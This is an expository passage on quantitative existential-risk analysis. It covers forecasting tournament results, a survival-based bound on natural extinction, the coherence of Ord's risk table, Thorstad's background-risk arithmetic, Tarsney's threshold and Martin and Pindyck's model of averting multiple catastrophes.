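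All but the last row are now of historical interest. The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The forecasts also depended heavily on when advanced AI would arrive. In a follow-up survey, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can fully substitute for human labour, had arrived by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1%. Without it, the same people's median for extinction by AI was 0.225%. The corresponding medians for experts were 6% and 2%. The unconditional numbers are therefore of little use to a reader who expects such systems well before 2070.

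It is also unclear which group to believe. The gap is widest for disease, where Clancy calculates that the experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times that of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risk unusually seriously. Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower risks from AI, 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among experts. However, superforecasters scored well on that measure mainly by predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members talk to each other a lot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

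The wording of a question can affect estimates even more than the respondent's expertise does. When the organisers asked the public about extinction, the median answer was 5% for one version of the question and one in 15 million for another.

The choice of outcome can also reverse the order of the sources. The tournament's superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people and AI a 2.13% chance, but they put the probability of extinction from AI at about five times that from nuclear war. The 10% for AI in the 2026 survey is therefore not comparable with Ord's 10%.

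The 2026 survey is nevertheless the best evidence on how forecasters handle mixed cases. If AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2%, and attributes about 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI. If it progresses rapidly and can match or surpass the best humans, the figures are 10% and 67%. Some respondents who attributed a high share to AI reasoned that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that one without AI is hard to imagine. Others disagreed and treated nuclear war, for example, as a substantial separate risk. Part of the disagreement could therefore be about how to classify disasters that involve AI, since two people might agree on the probability of every possible disaster and still report very different shares for AI.

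### A bound on natural extinction from 200,000 years of survival

Of these hazards, only the natural ones have a long record. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) bounds the combined risk from all natural hazards, known and unknown, using the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived them for at least 200,000 years. It does not estimate the risks from asteroids, supervolcanoes and other hazards separately, because any such list might omit something.

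With a constant natural extinction rate μ per year, the probability of surviving t years is exp(−μt). A rate is implausible if it would have made our survival a freak event. Setting exp(−200,000μ) equal to one in a million gives

μ = ln(1,000,000)/200,000 = 0.000069,

or about one in 14,000 per year. A higher rate would have given humanity less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long. With a weaker standard of one in ten, the limit is about one in 87,000 per year. If the record begins with the genus *Homo* two million years ago, the same standard gives one in 870,000.

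The three limits are about 0.0069, 0.0012 and 0.00012 per century. The standing example's natural hazard of 0.001 is just below the second. At that rate, humanity would have had a 14% chance of surviving its first 2,000 centuries. At Ord's figure for total natural risk, one in 10,000 per century, the chance would have been 82%.

The calculation assumes that natural hazards are no worse now than for our ancestors. This is reasonable for asteroids but doubtful for diseases. A virus that passes from a bat to a person is natural, but aircraft can carry it across the world in a day. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge such boundary cases, and Ord does not classify naturally arising pandemics as a natural risk. The limit also applies only to extinction. We can infer very little from 200,000 years of survival about the chance that an eruption would permanently end industrial civilisation.

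A subtler objection is that only survivors can do the calculation. If science takes a long time to develop, any species that can date its own fossils will find a long record of survival, however dangerous its world. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test this with several models of how long science takes to appear. If science appears by chance at a constant rate, the one-in-ten limit rises only from 0.000012 to at most 0.000019 per year, even when that rate is extremely low. This is because in a very dangerous world, the few species that developed science would mostly have done so early, and would find a short record. If extinction occurred every thousand years on average and science took a million, a typical species that developed science would look back on about a thousand years.

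The bound fails if science can only develop after a fixed period of nearly 200,000 years. Every observer would then see a record of that length, so it would provide almost no information about the danger. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this implausible because biological and cultural change always involves some chance. Their limit is also consistent with the extinction rates of other mammals and the lifespans of related human species, which supports it but is not conclusive.

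Nothing similar exists for AI, nuclear weapons or engineered disease. By the same one-in-ten standard, eighty years without a nuclear extinction rules out only rates above 2.9 per century.

### Do the figures add up?

The total risk is the sum of the entries if they are cumulative incidences, or one minus the product of the chances of surviving each source if they are independent stand-alone probabilities. Comparing both results with a published total gives some indication of which kind the entries are.

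Ord's entries are one in 10 for AI, one in 30 each for engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-made risks, one in 50 for other human-made risks, one in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and one in 10,000 each for naturally arising pandemics and for all natural risks. They sum to 19.0%. Multiplying the chances of survival gives

0.9 × (29/30)² × 0.98 × 0.999³ × 0.9999² = 0.822,

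so the total under independence is about 17.8%. Ord reports one in six, or 16.7%.

A total of 19.0% is one in 5.3, which would round to one in five, while 17.8% is one in 5.6, which rounds to one in six. The table therefore makes slightly better sense as a list of independent stand-alone probabilities, and the total could be even lower if the dangers tend to occur in the same futures. But this is weak evidence because the entries are also rounded, and Ord warns that each could easily be three times too high or too low. Under independence, the total would be 11.8% with AI at one in 30 and 36.1% with AI at three in 10, a range much wider than the gap between 17.8% and 19.0%.

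The tournament's figures are further apart. The superforecasters' median probabilities of extinction were 0.38% for AI, 0.074% for nuclear war, 0.01% for engineered pathogens, 0.0018% for natural pathogens and 0.0043% for other natural causes. These sum to 0.47%, and assuming independence lowers the total by less than 0.001 percentage points. But when the organisers asked separately about extinction from any cause, the median was 1%.

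One explanation is that superforecasters saw a further risk of about 0.5% outside the listed sources. If so, they thought unlisted causes were more dangerous than AI. The other explanation is that the medians for individual sources need not sum to the median for the total. Suppose three forecasters each put the total at 1%, but one assigns it all to AI, another to nuclear war and the third to disease. Each forecaster is coherent, but the median is 1% for the total and zero for every source.

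Another problem is that the experts' row of the table may not match any one person's beliefs. In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median domain expert puts total extinction risk at 6%. The medians for AI, engineered disease and nuclear war sum to 4.55%, but they come from different specialists. Only the 29 AI experts contributed to the 3% for AI.

Overlap has the opposite effect. The tournament's AI question was whether AI would "cause" extinction, while the disease questions that Clancy quotes were whether an engineered pathogen would be "the cause of death" for more than 1% of people. A pathogen designed by AI could satisfy both. The forecasts of extinction by pathogen also came from a separate one-shot survey, given at the beginning and end of the tournament. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* explains that the organisers left the question out of the main tournament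 for fear of spreading dangerous information.

To test for coherence properly, we would need each forecaster's own answers. The 2026 survey partly addresses this, because the Forecasting Research Institute calculated AI's share of the risk for each respondent and then took the median of those shares.

### When splitting a source changes the answer

Dividing a hazard into parts should not change the total. If AI's 0.12 is split into 0.07 for misalignment and 0.05 for misuse, the total hazard is still 0.191. But people who know very little about a danger often start from a default probability, so the number of items on the list can determine the result.

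Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, provide a clean example. They imagine many civilisations, each of which faces N independent threats. For each threat they start with a uniform prior on the fraction of civilisations that survive it, meaning that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely before any evidence comes in. The average of that prior is one half. Since the threats are independent, the expected fraction surviving all of them is the product of N halves:

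expected survival = 2^(−N).

With one threat, the chance of survival is 50%, and with four it is 6.25%. Listing misaligned AI and misused AI separately makes five threats and halves the chance of survival to 3.1%, although nobody has learned anything new about AI.

The extra danger comes from giving each item on the list its own uniform prior. If f is the fraction surviving a threat, −ln f is the hazard accumulated while the threat lasts. A uniform prior on f gives this hazard an exponential prior with mean 1. Each new item therefore adds 1 to the expected total hazard, whether it is a new danger or comes from splitting an old one in two.

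We can avoid this problem by applying the prior to the whole source before dividing it. For a source split into two independent parts, we can give each part's accumulated hazard a gamma distribution with shape parameter 1/2 and scale 1. Their sum then has the original exponential distribution. Expected survival is 0.707 for each part and 0.5 for both together, the same as before the split. This requires knowing that the two parts belong to one source, so we still have to decide how to draw up the list.

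Gerig and colleagues also consider an unknown number of threats. In one version, half of all civilisations survive each threat, and the probability of facing exactly N threats is (1 − s)s^N, where s is below 1 and a smaller s makes large numbers of threats less likely. The expected chance of survival is then (1 − s)/(1 − s/2). With s = 3/4, the average number of threats is three and the chance of survival is 40%, compared with 12.5% if there were certainly three threats. The chance is higher when the number is uncertain because most survivors come from worlds with few threats or none.

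## How the value of cutting one source depends on the others

Removing AI as a hazard reduces the probability of extinction before a given date, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on the date. Philosophers estimating the value of a safety programme therefore usually use humanity's expected remaining lifetime ("expected life") instead.

Under this measure, a programme that prevents extinction by disease might have little value, because humanity could still go extinct soon afterwards from AI, nuclear war or another hazard. The risk from the sources a programme doesn't address is called the background risk. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that some well-known estimates ignore this risk, and that correcting them can make safety work look far less valuable.

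### Thorstad's argument

Thorstad's example is biological risk, and the argument has five premises:

1. The value of the future is proportional to the number of centuries humanity survives. With a constant population of ten billion, each century contains 10^12 years of human life.
2. Nothing of value follows extinction.
3. Every century carries the same probability of extinction, r.
4. That probability is the sum r = b + n, where b is the risk from biological causes and n is the risk from everything else.
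5. A biosecurity programme lowers b and leaves n unchanged.

Here r is a probability per century, which is slightly smaller than the corresponding hazard. The sum b + n is exact if biological and other extinctions never occur in the same century, which Thorstad assumes for simplicity.

The chance of completing i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected number of completed centuries is

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = 1/r − 1.

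Suppose the programme permanently cuts biological risk by 1%. The total risk falls from r to r − 0.01b in every century, and expected life rises by

1/(r − 0.01b) − 1/r = 0.01b / (r(r − 0.01b)).

Now suppose the cut lasts for this century only. The chance of completing the century rises by 0.01b. If humanity completes it, it gets this century plus an average of 1/r − 1 more, which makes 1/r altogether. The gain is therefore

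0.01b × 1/r = 0.01b/r.

A one-century cut has a single chance to save humanity, and background risk affects only how long humanity lasts afterwards, so it counts once in this formula. A permanent cut has a new chance in every century that humanity reaches, for an average of 1/r chances, and each rescue is worth 1/(r − 0.01b) centuries. A higher background risk reduces both the number of chances and the value of each, so it counts roughly twice.

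With b at 0.05 and r at 0.2, the permanent cut adds about fifteen months of expected life and the one-century cut adds three months. If the total risk r were 0.1 with the same b, the permanent cut would add five years and the one-century cut would add six months. Halving the total risk roughly quadruples the value of the permanent cut and doubles that of the one-century cut.

Most real measures last for some time in between. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, gives the examples of a law restricting AI computing power, which the next government might repeal after five years, and a shield in space that protects the Earth from asteroids for thousands of years. With constant risk, a cut lasting P centuries captures a fraction

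1 − (1 − r + 0.01b)^P

of the permanent gain. This is the probability that humanity goes extinct within those P centuries despite the cut. At r = 0.2, a ten-century cut captures about 89% of the permanent gain, compared with about 10% at r = 0.01. If the world is very dangerous, it hardly matters whether a safeguard lasts a thousand years or for ever.

### The price of a year of life

Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie published the best-known estimate of the value of biosecurity in 2017. They considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological extinction by 1%, with 10^16 years of future life at stake (ten billion people for a million years). Their three models of the risk gave very different values of b. Thorstad kept their other assumptions and recalculated the cost per year of life with background risk included.

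| Biological risk per century | Original cost per life-year | Permanent cut, r = 0.2 | Permanent cut, r = 0.01 | One-century cut, r = 0.2 | One-century cut, r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% | $0.125–0.50 | $50–200 | $0.25–0.50 | $250–1,000 | $25–50 |
| 0.005% to 0.014% | $18–50 | $7,100–20,000 | $18–50 | $36,000–100,000 | $1,800–5,000 |
| 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31–1,600 | $12,500–625,000 | $31–1,600 | $62,500–3.1 million | $3,100–156,000 |

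Two figures in the top row differ from Thorstad's. The formulas give $0.50 instead of his $5.00, and $25 instead of his $13, because b cannot exceed a total risk of 1%.

Thorstad compares these costs with the roughly $100 per year of life that the best global health charities achieve. At r = 0.2, biosecurity meets that benchmark only if the cut is permanent and biological risk is at least 1% per century. Many governments will pay tens of thousands of dollars for a year of life, and several of the less favourable estimates still meet that threshold.

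At r = 0.01, the permanent cut costs, by coincidence, almost exactly what Millett and Snyder-Beattie originally estimated. It has about 100 chances to save humanity, each worth about 100 centuries, which gives about 10,000 centuries, or the million years in their estimate. Thorstad takes them to be valuing a cut in every century, but their formula multiplies one century's reduction in risk by the full million years. Read literally, the formula describes a one-century cut after which nothing else threatens humanity.

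### When the total risk cancels out

A programme might instead cut the risk from every source by the same fraction f for one century. The chance of completing the century then rises by fr, and completing it is still worth 1/r centuries, so the gain is

fr × 1/r = f.

The total risk cancels out because, in a more dangerous world, the programme has more risk to remove but a shorter future to save. Thorstad's companion paper, *High risk, low reward*, illustrates this with two cases. Halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% adds half a century of expected life, and so does halving it from 2% to 1%. Even a programme that removed all of this century's risk would add only one century, whatever the initial risk.

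Cutting one source's risk b by a fraction f for one century adds f × b/r, where b/r is the source's share of the total risk r. Background risk lowers this gain by reducing that share.

The cancellation also depends on every century being equally valuable. If value grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, cutting all risk by a fraction f for one century is worth f/r times the value of the present century. For a 10% cut, that is 0.5 times the present century's value at r = 0.2 and 50 times at r = 0.002. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the multiples are 4.5 and nearly 50,000. The cut is worth less when risk is high because growth puts more of the value in the distant future, which a dangerous world is unlikely to reach.

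### Permanent cuts reinforce one another

If the hazards are constant, expected life is one divided by the total hazard. The table shows expected life in the running example when each hazard in turn is permanently removed.

| Hazards removed | Total hazard per century | Expected life in centuries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.191 | 5.2 |
| Biological | 0.141 | 7.1 |
| AI | 0.071 | 14.1 |
| AI and biological | 0.021 | 47.6 |
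| AI, biological and nuclear | 0.001 | 1,000 |

Removing AI risk alone adds 8.8 centuries, and removing biological risk alone adds 1.9. Removing both adds 42.4, about four times the sum of the separate gains, because cutting the 0.05 biological risk makes far more difference once AI risk is gone and the total is 0.071 than when the total is 0.191.

The effect is even stronger for the nuclear hazard. Removing it adds 0.6 centuries if the other hazards remain, and 952 if the AI and biological hazards have already been removed. A funder who assumes that nobody else will succeed would therefore rank nuclear security last, but the same work could be worth over a thousand times more if others are likely to deal with the AI and biological hazards.

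Hazard cuts that last one century barely reinforce one another, because each only raises the chance of surviving that same century. Halving the AI hazard for a century adds 0.29 centuries, halving the biological hazard adds 0.12, and halving both adds 0.42.

Economists have studied a similar effect in the prevention of ordinary diseases. *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks* (Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin, 1999) objects that evaluations of health programmes usually count only the effect on the targeted disease. An earlier version, *Disease Complementarities and the Evaluation of Public Health Interventions*, explains that people have more reason to protect themselves against one cause of death if they are likely to survive the others, so a vaccine can make it worthwhile to prevent diseases it does not target. *Health investment complementarities under competing risks* (Dow,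 Philipson and colleagues, 1997) used data from the United Nations immunisation programme and found evidence of such spillovers between causes of death linked by people's behaviour rather than by biology.

Their theory also included a stronger claim, that people will try to equalise their risks from different causes. Chang (2002), in *A Theory of Health Investment under Competing Mortality Risks*, shows that this holds only if the dates at which the causes would strike are certain. If AI were sure to cause extinction in the year 2500 and a disease in 3000, delaying the disease would be pointless unless the AI extinction were also delayed past 3000. With random dates, the disease might come first, so reducing its hazard always helps. In the standing example, humanity would survive an average of 8.3 centuries if AI were the only hazard, but 5.2 with all four. The three less dangerous sources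 account for the difference.

Chang also finds that a small permanent cut in one source's hazard lengthens expected life in proportion to that source's share of the total hazard. A 1% cut lengthens expected life by about 0.63% for AI and about 0.26% for the biological hazard. How much people will spend on prevention also depends on how much consumption they must give up. Chang shows that different kinds of prevention can even become substitutes if they do not reinforce one another strongly enough.

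The same arithmetic applies to humanity, but the same behaviour might not follow. A person who avoids one disease personally gains from avoiding the next. If governments made AI safe, the extra centuries of human survival would mostly benefit people not yet born, so governments might not try any harder to prevent pandemics.

### The risk that remains later

The main reply to Thorstad is that the formula uses r for both the risk humanity faces now and the risk it will face in every later century. These could be very different, and only the later risk determines how much future humanity gains by avoiding extinction now.

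In the standing example, halving the AI hazard for one century raises the chance of surviving that century by 5.1 percentage points, from 82.6% to 87.7%. The table shows the value of this reduction under different assumptions about the hazard afterwards.

| Hazards that remain after this century | Later total per century | Centuries added by halving AI hazard this century |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.191 | 0.3 |
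| All except AI | 0.071 | 0.7 |
| Nuclear and natural | 0.021 | 2.5 |
| Natural only | 0.001 | 51 |

The gain is about 170 times larger in the bottom row than in the top row, although the present danger and the programme are the same in both. But most of that increase depends on all three human-made hazards disappearing. If AI is a transition risk but disease and nuclear war remain as dangerous as before, the gain is 0.7 centuries instead of 51.

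*High risk, low reward* uses "time of perils" for the view that risk is high now but will drop to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. On this view, cutting risk now is worth much more if the drop comes soon. Suppose total risk is 20% per century and later falls to 0.1%. A 10% cut in all risk this century is then worth 16 centuries if the dangerous period lasts for two centuries, 2.8 if it lasts for ten and 0.1 if it lasts for fifty. The last value is so low because humanity would almost certainly not survive fifty centuries at 20% risk.

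The risk also has to stay low. Nick Bostrom has described a future in which a billion people live on Earth for a billion years. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to keep the total extinction risk below about two in a million per century. The natural hazard alone in the standing example is about 500 times that limit.

Thorstad considers three reasons to expect such a fall in risk and finds none convincing. One is that humanity will become wiser, as Carl Sagan and Toby Ord hope. Thorstad replies that familiar improvements are too small. If a country with 5% of the world's people began to act for everyone, it would have twenty times as many people to protect, which might make preventing extinction twenty times as important to it. But the hypothesis requires risk to fall by several orders of magnitude.

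Another reason comes from an economic growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which people who are already rich gain little from consuming more, so they spend more on safety and risk eventually falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that consumption drives risk in this model, whereas the danger from AI and engineered disease comes from technology. The model also assumes that society divides its resources optimally, which seems unlikely when every country would prefer to leave the problem to the others.

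The third possibility, settling other planets, would help against asteroids and other natural hazards, but these are a tiny part of the total risk. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would be safe from a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth, or from people determined to spread a pathogen.

The paper deliberately leaves out the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single body able to manage the other risks. This omission is serious because AI is arguably the only one of these routes out of the period that could work within a century or two.

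A lack of good arguments that risk will fall is also not enough to support Thorstad's conclusion. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) disputes that conclusion, and uncertainty about future risk supports the critics. A 1% chance that the total hazard falls to 0.001 after this century adds 0.5 centuries to the expected gain from halving the AI hazard, which is more than the 0.3 centuries gained if nothing changes. To treat the possibility as unimportant, a sceptic would need to put its probability well below 0.6%.

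Three inconclusive arguments do not justify that much confidence about future centuries. But the probability could be that low if the sources have to become safe separately. If AI, biological and nuclear hazards each had an independent 10% chance of disappearing after this century, the chance of all three disappearing would be 0.1%, which would contribute 0.05 centuries. If one development, such as much better international government, would remove either all three or none, a 10% chance of removing them would contribute 5 centuries.

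Anyone who claims that cutting one source of risk has very large value must argue for a mechanism that would soon lower every major hazard and keep them all low. A sceptic can reply that no such mechanism is at all likely, or that small chances of enormous futures should not dominate our decisions. Better estimates of the hazards would not settle this last objection, because it is about how to make decisions under uncertainty.

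### Tarsney's threshold

Christian Tarsney's model, which Thorstad discusses, represents background risk as "exogenous nullifying events", which a programme does not influence and which later cancel the difference it made. If humanity avoids extinction from AI but dies in an unrelated pandemic three centuries later, the pandemic nullifies the earlier success from then on. Tarsney also allows for positive nullifying events, which would bring about the good outcome even if the programme had failed. Thorstad assumes these cannot happen, which favours the programme.

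Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. One reliably provides 10,000 quality-adjusted life years, each equivalent to a year in good health. The other slightly raises the probability that humanity survives the next thousand years. If humanity survives, it then settles the stars in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star it reaches adds 5% of the Earth's present value. Spending on survival is better if the annual extinction risk is below 0.000135, or about 1.34% per century.

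The total hazard in the standing example is fourteen times this threshold. Removing AI and biological risk would leave 2.1% per century, which is still above the threshold. The programme passes only if nuclear risk is also removed, which would leave only the 0.1% from natural hazards.

Background risk matters much more here than in Thorstad's own formulas. The number of stars within reach grows with the cube of time, which makes the value of survival roughly proportional to

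∫ t³ exp(−rt) dt = 6/r⁴, with t running from 0 to infinity.

Halving the background risk therefore makes survival about sixteen times as valuable.

Thorstad thinks the expansion is unrealistically fast, because settlers with plenty of resources would have no reason to leave immediately. If they spend a thousand years at each star before moving on five light-years, the threshold falls to 0.0000145 per year, or 0.145% per century. Expansion is then twenty times slower, so humanity has reached about 8,000 times fewer stars by any given date. But because of the fourth power, a roughly ninefold reduction in background risk is enough to compensate. The natural hazard of 0.1% would still be below the threshold.

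### Does more danger weaken the incentive to prevent it?

People could respond to background risk in the same way as these formulas, by caring less about a future they might never see. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, model this response. Let m be the chance in each period that a given person dies of an individual cause, and M the chance that humanity goes extinct. A selfish person gives consumption t periods from now the weight

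(1 − m)^t (1 − M)^t,

because the person must survive both dangers to enjoy it. Someone who cares equally about descendants, in a family of constant size, uses only (1 − M)^t. Births replace the relatives who die, so individual deaths do not reduce the family's expected consumption. No number of children can insure a family against extinction.

People who come to believe that extinction is more likely should become less patient, however much they care about their descendants. Growiec and Prettner conclude from a model that a higher risk of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it, and suggest that this helps explain why humanity spends so little on prevention. They do not test this result on anyone's actual behaviour.

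They allow one exception, for interventions that people believe will lower the risk. This exception covers most of the cases that matter, because few people would pay for a safety programme they did not expect to work. Whether more danger makes such a programme more or less valuable depends on which source is more dangerous and how long the reduction in risk lasts.

If the AI hazard in the standing example is 0.24 per century instead of 0.12, halving the biological hazard for a century is worth less, 0.07 centuries instead of 0.12, because AI is part of the background risk. Halving the AI hazard for a century is worth more, 0.35 centuries instead of 0.29, and removing it permanently adds 10.9 centuries instead of 8.8. The paradox does appear if the programme permanently halves the AI hazard. This adds 2.4 centuries in the original example but only 2.0 if AI is twice as dangerous, because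 the remaining half is large enough to keep the future short.

Evidence that AI is more likely to cause extinction is therefore a reason to do less about disease, other things being equal, but not generally a reason to do less about AI.

### Excusing a new risk because others are larger

The same reasoning seems to excuse people who create new dangers, because a small added risk shortens humanity's expected life by less when the world is already dangerous. In the running example, adding a hazard of 0.001 for one century shortens expected life by about six months. If natural hazards were the only other risk, the same addition would shorten it by a century.

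Physicists and administrators considered a version of this argument around 2000, when critics worried that a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Kent (2003) calls it "the argument of dominant risk" in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. On the simplest version, people may create a new danger as long as the dangers they already face are larger. A stricter version compares the new danger only with natural ones that nobody can avoid. An asteroid ten kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might not kill everyone. This "asteroid test" would therefore allow an artificial extinction risk below about one in a billion per year.

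Kent rejects the argument because one risk, however large, does not justify adding another that we could easily avoid. Everyone now alive will very probably die within 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not defend itself by pointing out that natural causes kill far more. Kent adds that asteroids are not a good standard for unavoidable risk, since people could learn to deflect them. Kent admits that many thoughtful people accept some version of the argument, and that the objection is a sketch that deserves fuller discussion.

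The background-risk formula measures only the loss of future centuries, so it does not fix the argument. With eight billion people alive, a 0.001 probability of extinction means eight million expected deaths, and other hazards hardly change that figure. Kent makes a similar calculation for the collider. One group of physicists put an upper bound of two in 100 million on the probability of disaster and described that bound as safe. With six billion people alive at the time, it allowed up to 120 expected deaths, and Kent thinks no government would have approved the experiment if it had been certain to kill that many people.

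The argument also sets no limit on the number of new risks. A hundred projects that each just passed the asteroid test would together be at least ten times as dangerous as the asteroids. If the comparison is with all existing risks, including artificial ones, each project that goes ahead makes the next one easier to approve.

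## Catastrophes that cause losses without ending humanity

A nuclear bomb in one city, or a pandemic like that of 1918, would leave most people alive and exposed to later hazards. Thorstad's formulas show that background risk lowers the value of preventing extinction from one source. When people survive the background disasters, the risk of those disasters usually raises that value.

Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, model several types of catastrophe that each strike at random, at a constant average rate. Each type can strike repeatedly, and each strike permanently reduces consumption (the goods and services people use) by a random fraction. Consumption otherwise grows steadily.

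They measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe by society's willingness to pay, the largest fraction of consumption it would give up, now and for ever, to eliminate the threat. If people would give up at most 10% of their consumption for ever to end pandemics, their willingness to pay is 10%. The cost is the permanent tax on consumption needed to fund eliminating the threat.

The results depend on relative risk aversion, written η, which measures how much more an extra dollar matters to people when they are poorer. Halving someone's consumption makes an extra dollar worth twice as much to them if η is 1, four times as much if η is 2 and sixteen times as much if η is 4. Estimates in finance and macroeconomics mostly fall between 2 and 5.

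### Two disasters that each halve consumption

Martin and Pindyck's simplest example has two periods, today and a later date. Consumption is 1 in both unless a disaster halves it at the later date. With η = 2, welfare in each period is −1 divided by consumption.

Suppose there is only one disaster and it is certain to happen. Consumption is 1 today and 0.5 later, so total welfare is −(1 + 2) = −3. Averting the disaster by giving up a fraction w of consumption in both periods would give total welfare of −2/(1 − w). The two welfare levels are equal when w is one third, so willingness to pay is 33%.

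If a second disaster would also halve consumption and both strike, later consumption is 0.25 and welfare is −(1 + 4) = −5. Giving up a share w of consumption to avert one of them results in welfare of −3/(1 − w), which equals −5 when w is 40%. The second disaster therefore raises willingness to pay to avert the first from 33% to 40%. The first disaster now destroys less consumption, 0.25 instead of 0.5, but the people losing it are poorer and miss each unit more. When η is above 1, the greater value of each unit outweighs the smaller loss. The two effects cancel when η is 1, and when η is below 1 the second disaster lowers willingness to pay to avert the first.

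Averting both disasters gives −2/(1 − w), which equals −5 when w is 60%. This is less than the 80% we would get by adding the 40% for each disaster. Once society has dealt with one disaster, only the other is left, and averting it is worth a third of the remaining 60% of consumption, or 20 percentage points.

When averting each disaster costs 35% of consumption, welfare is −5 if society averts neither, −4.62 if it averts one and −4.73 if it averts both. The best choice is to avert exactly one, and it does not matter which. Averting the first is worth 40% of consumption, more than the 35% it costs, but averting the second is then worth only 33%.

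The second protection is a worse buy once the first is in place because the first disaster, which made the second protection worth 40%, is no longer a threat. Martin and Pindyck instead explain this by saying that paying for the first protection makes any further sacrifice more painful. That is true, but being poorer also makes the second protection more valuable, in the same proportion.

### Benefits add and costs multiply

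For any number of catastrophes, let w_i be the willingness to pay to avert catastrophe i while all the others remain, and τ_i the tax needed to avert it. Martin and Pindyck convert both into proportional changes in welfare:

B_i = (1 − w_i)^(1−η) − 1 and K_i = (1 − τ_i)^(1−η) − 1.

Society should choose the set of catastrophes that maximises

(1 + the sum of the B_i) / (the product of the (1 + K_i)),

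where the sum and the product cover only the catastrophes in the set. Averting nothing scores 1.

Costs multiply because each tax takes a fraction of what the others leave. Benefits add for much the same reason that hazards do. Let δ be the rate of time preference, the rate at which people discount future welfare simply because it is in the future, and g the growth rate of consumption. Without catastrophes, society discounts future consumption at the rate ρ = δ + (η − 1)g. Each type of catastrophe reduces this rate by an amount h_i, equal to its yearly frequency times the average of z^(1−η) − 1, where z is the fraction of consumption that survives a strike. If D is the rate left after subtracting every h_i, then

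B_i = h_i/D.

The h_i add up, so the benefits do too. In the formula, more catastrophes mean a smaller D, so background risk raises willingness to pay.

If society is already averting catastrophe 1, it should avert catastrophe 2 only if B_2/K_2 is greater than 1 + B_1. Suppose η is 3, averting the first alone is worth 60% of consumption, and averting the second alone is worth 20% and costs 10%. Averting both is worth only 61.7%. Once society is averting the first, averting the second is therefore worth about 4% of remaining consumption, less than half its cost.

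Averting the largest catastrophe first can also be a mistake. Martin and Pindyck give an example with η = 2 in which averting a large catastrophe is worth half of consumption and costs a third of it (B = 1, K = 0.5), while averting either of two smaller ones is worth three eighths and costs a fifth (B = 0.6, K = 0.25).

| Catastrophes averted | 1 + sum of benefits | Product of costs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
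| Large one only | 2.0 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| Large one and one small one | 2.6 | 1.88 | 1.39 |
| All three | 3.2 | 2.34 | 1.37 |
| Both small ones | 2.2 | 1.56 | 1.41 |

If society could avert only one catastrophe, it should choose the large one. A planner who started with that one would add one small one and stop, with a score of 1.39. Averting the two small ones instead costs 36% of consumption, little more than the 33% for the large one, and brings a fifth more benefit. Once both small ones are averted, averting the large one too would multiply the benefit by 1.45 but the cost by 1.5, so it is not worth doing. No shortcut works in general, and finding the best set can require checking every combination.

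Small catastrophes cause the same problem if there are enough of them. Suppose society faces a hundred identical ones, and averting each is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%. It should avert about 17 of them if risk aversion (η) is 2, nine if it is 3, six if it is 4, and only one if it is very high.

Martin and Pindyck present these results as a warning against judging catastrophes in isolation, but the 40% in the two-period example already takes the other catastrophe into account. A planner who ignored it would use the 33% figure and avert neither. In the general model, such a planner would never avert too many, because averting a catastrophe is worth least when it is the only one left. Averting too many comes from valuing each protection as though every other catastrophe will remain, and then buying all those that seem worth their cost.

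### Seven catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck apply the rule to seven threats, with growth and time preference both at 2% a year. They convert pandemic deaths into an equivalent loss of consumption. The table shows willingness to pay to avert each threat while the other six remain.

| Catastrophe | Years between events | Average loss | Cost | Worth at η = 2 | Avert? | Worth at η = 4 | Avert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
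| Pandemic | 50 | 17% | 2% | 15.9% | Yes | 30.9% | Yes |
| Climate | 250 | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | No | 18.0% | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 25 | 6% | 3% | 8.6% | Yes | 14.1% | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 25 | 3% | 3% | 4.7% | Yes | 7.9% | No |
| Floods | 6 | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | Yes | 9.6% | Yes |
| Storms | 7 | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | Yes | 8.2% | No |
| Earthquakes | 33 | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | No | 2.0% | No |

Averting any one of the seven catastrophes alone is worth more than it costs, but averting all of them is not the best policy at either level of risk aversion (η = 2 or η = 4). At η = 2, willingness to pay to avert each catastrophe alone sums to 46% of consumption, while willingness to pay to avert all seven together is 34%. The best policy averts the climate catastrophe at η = 4 but not at η = 2, because that catastrophe is rare but severe and high risk aversion gives severe losses much more weight.

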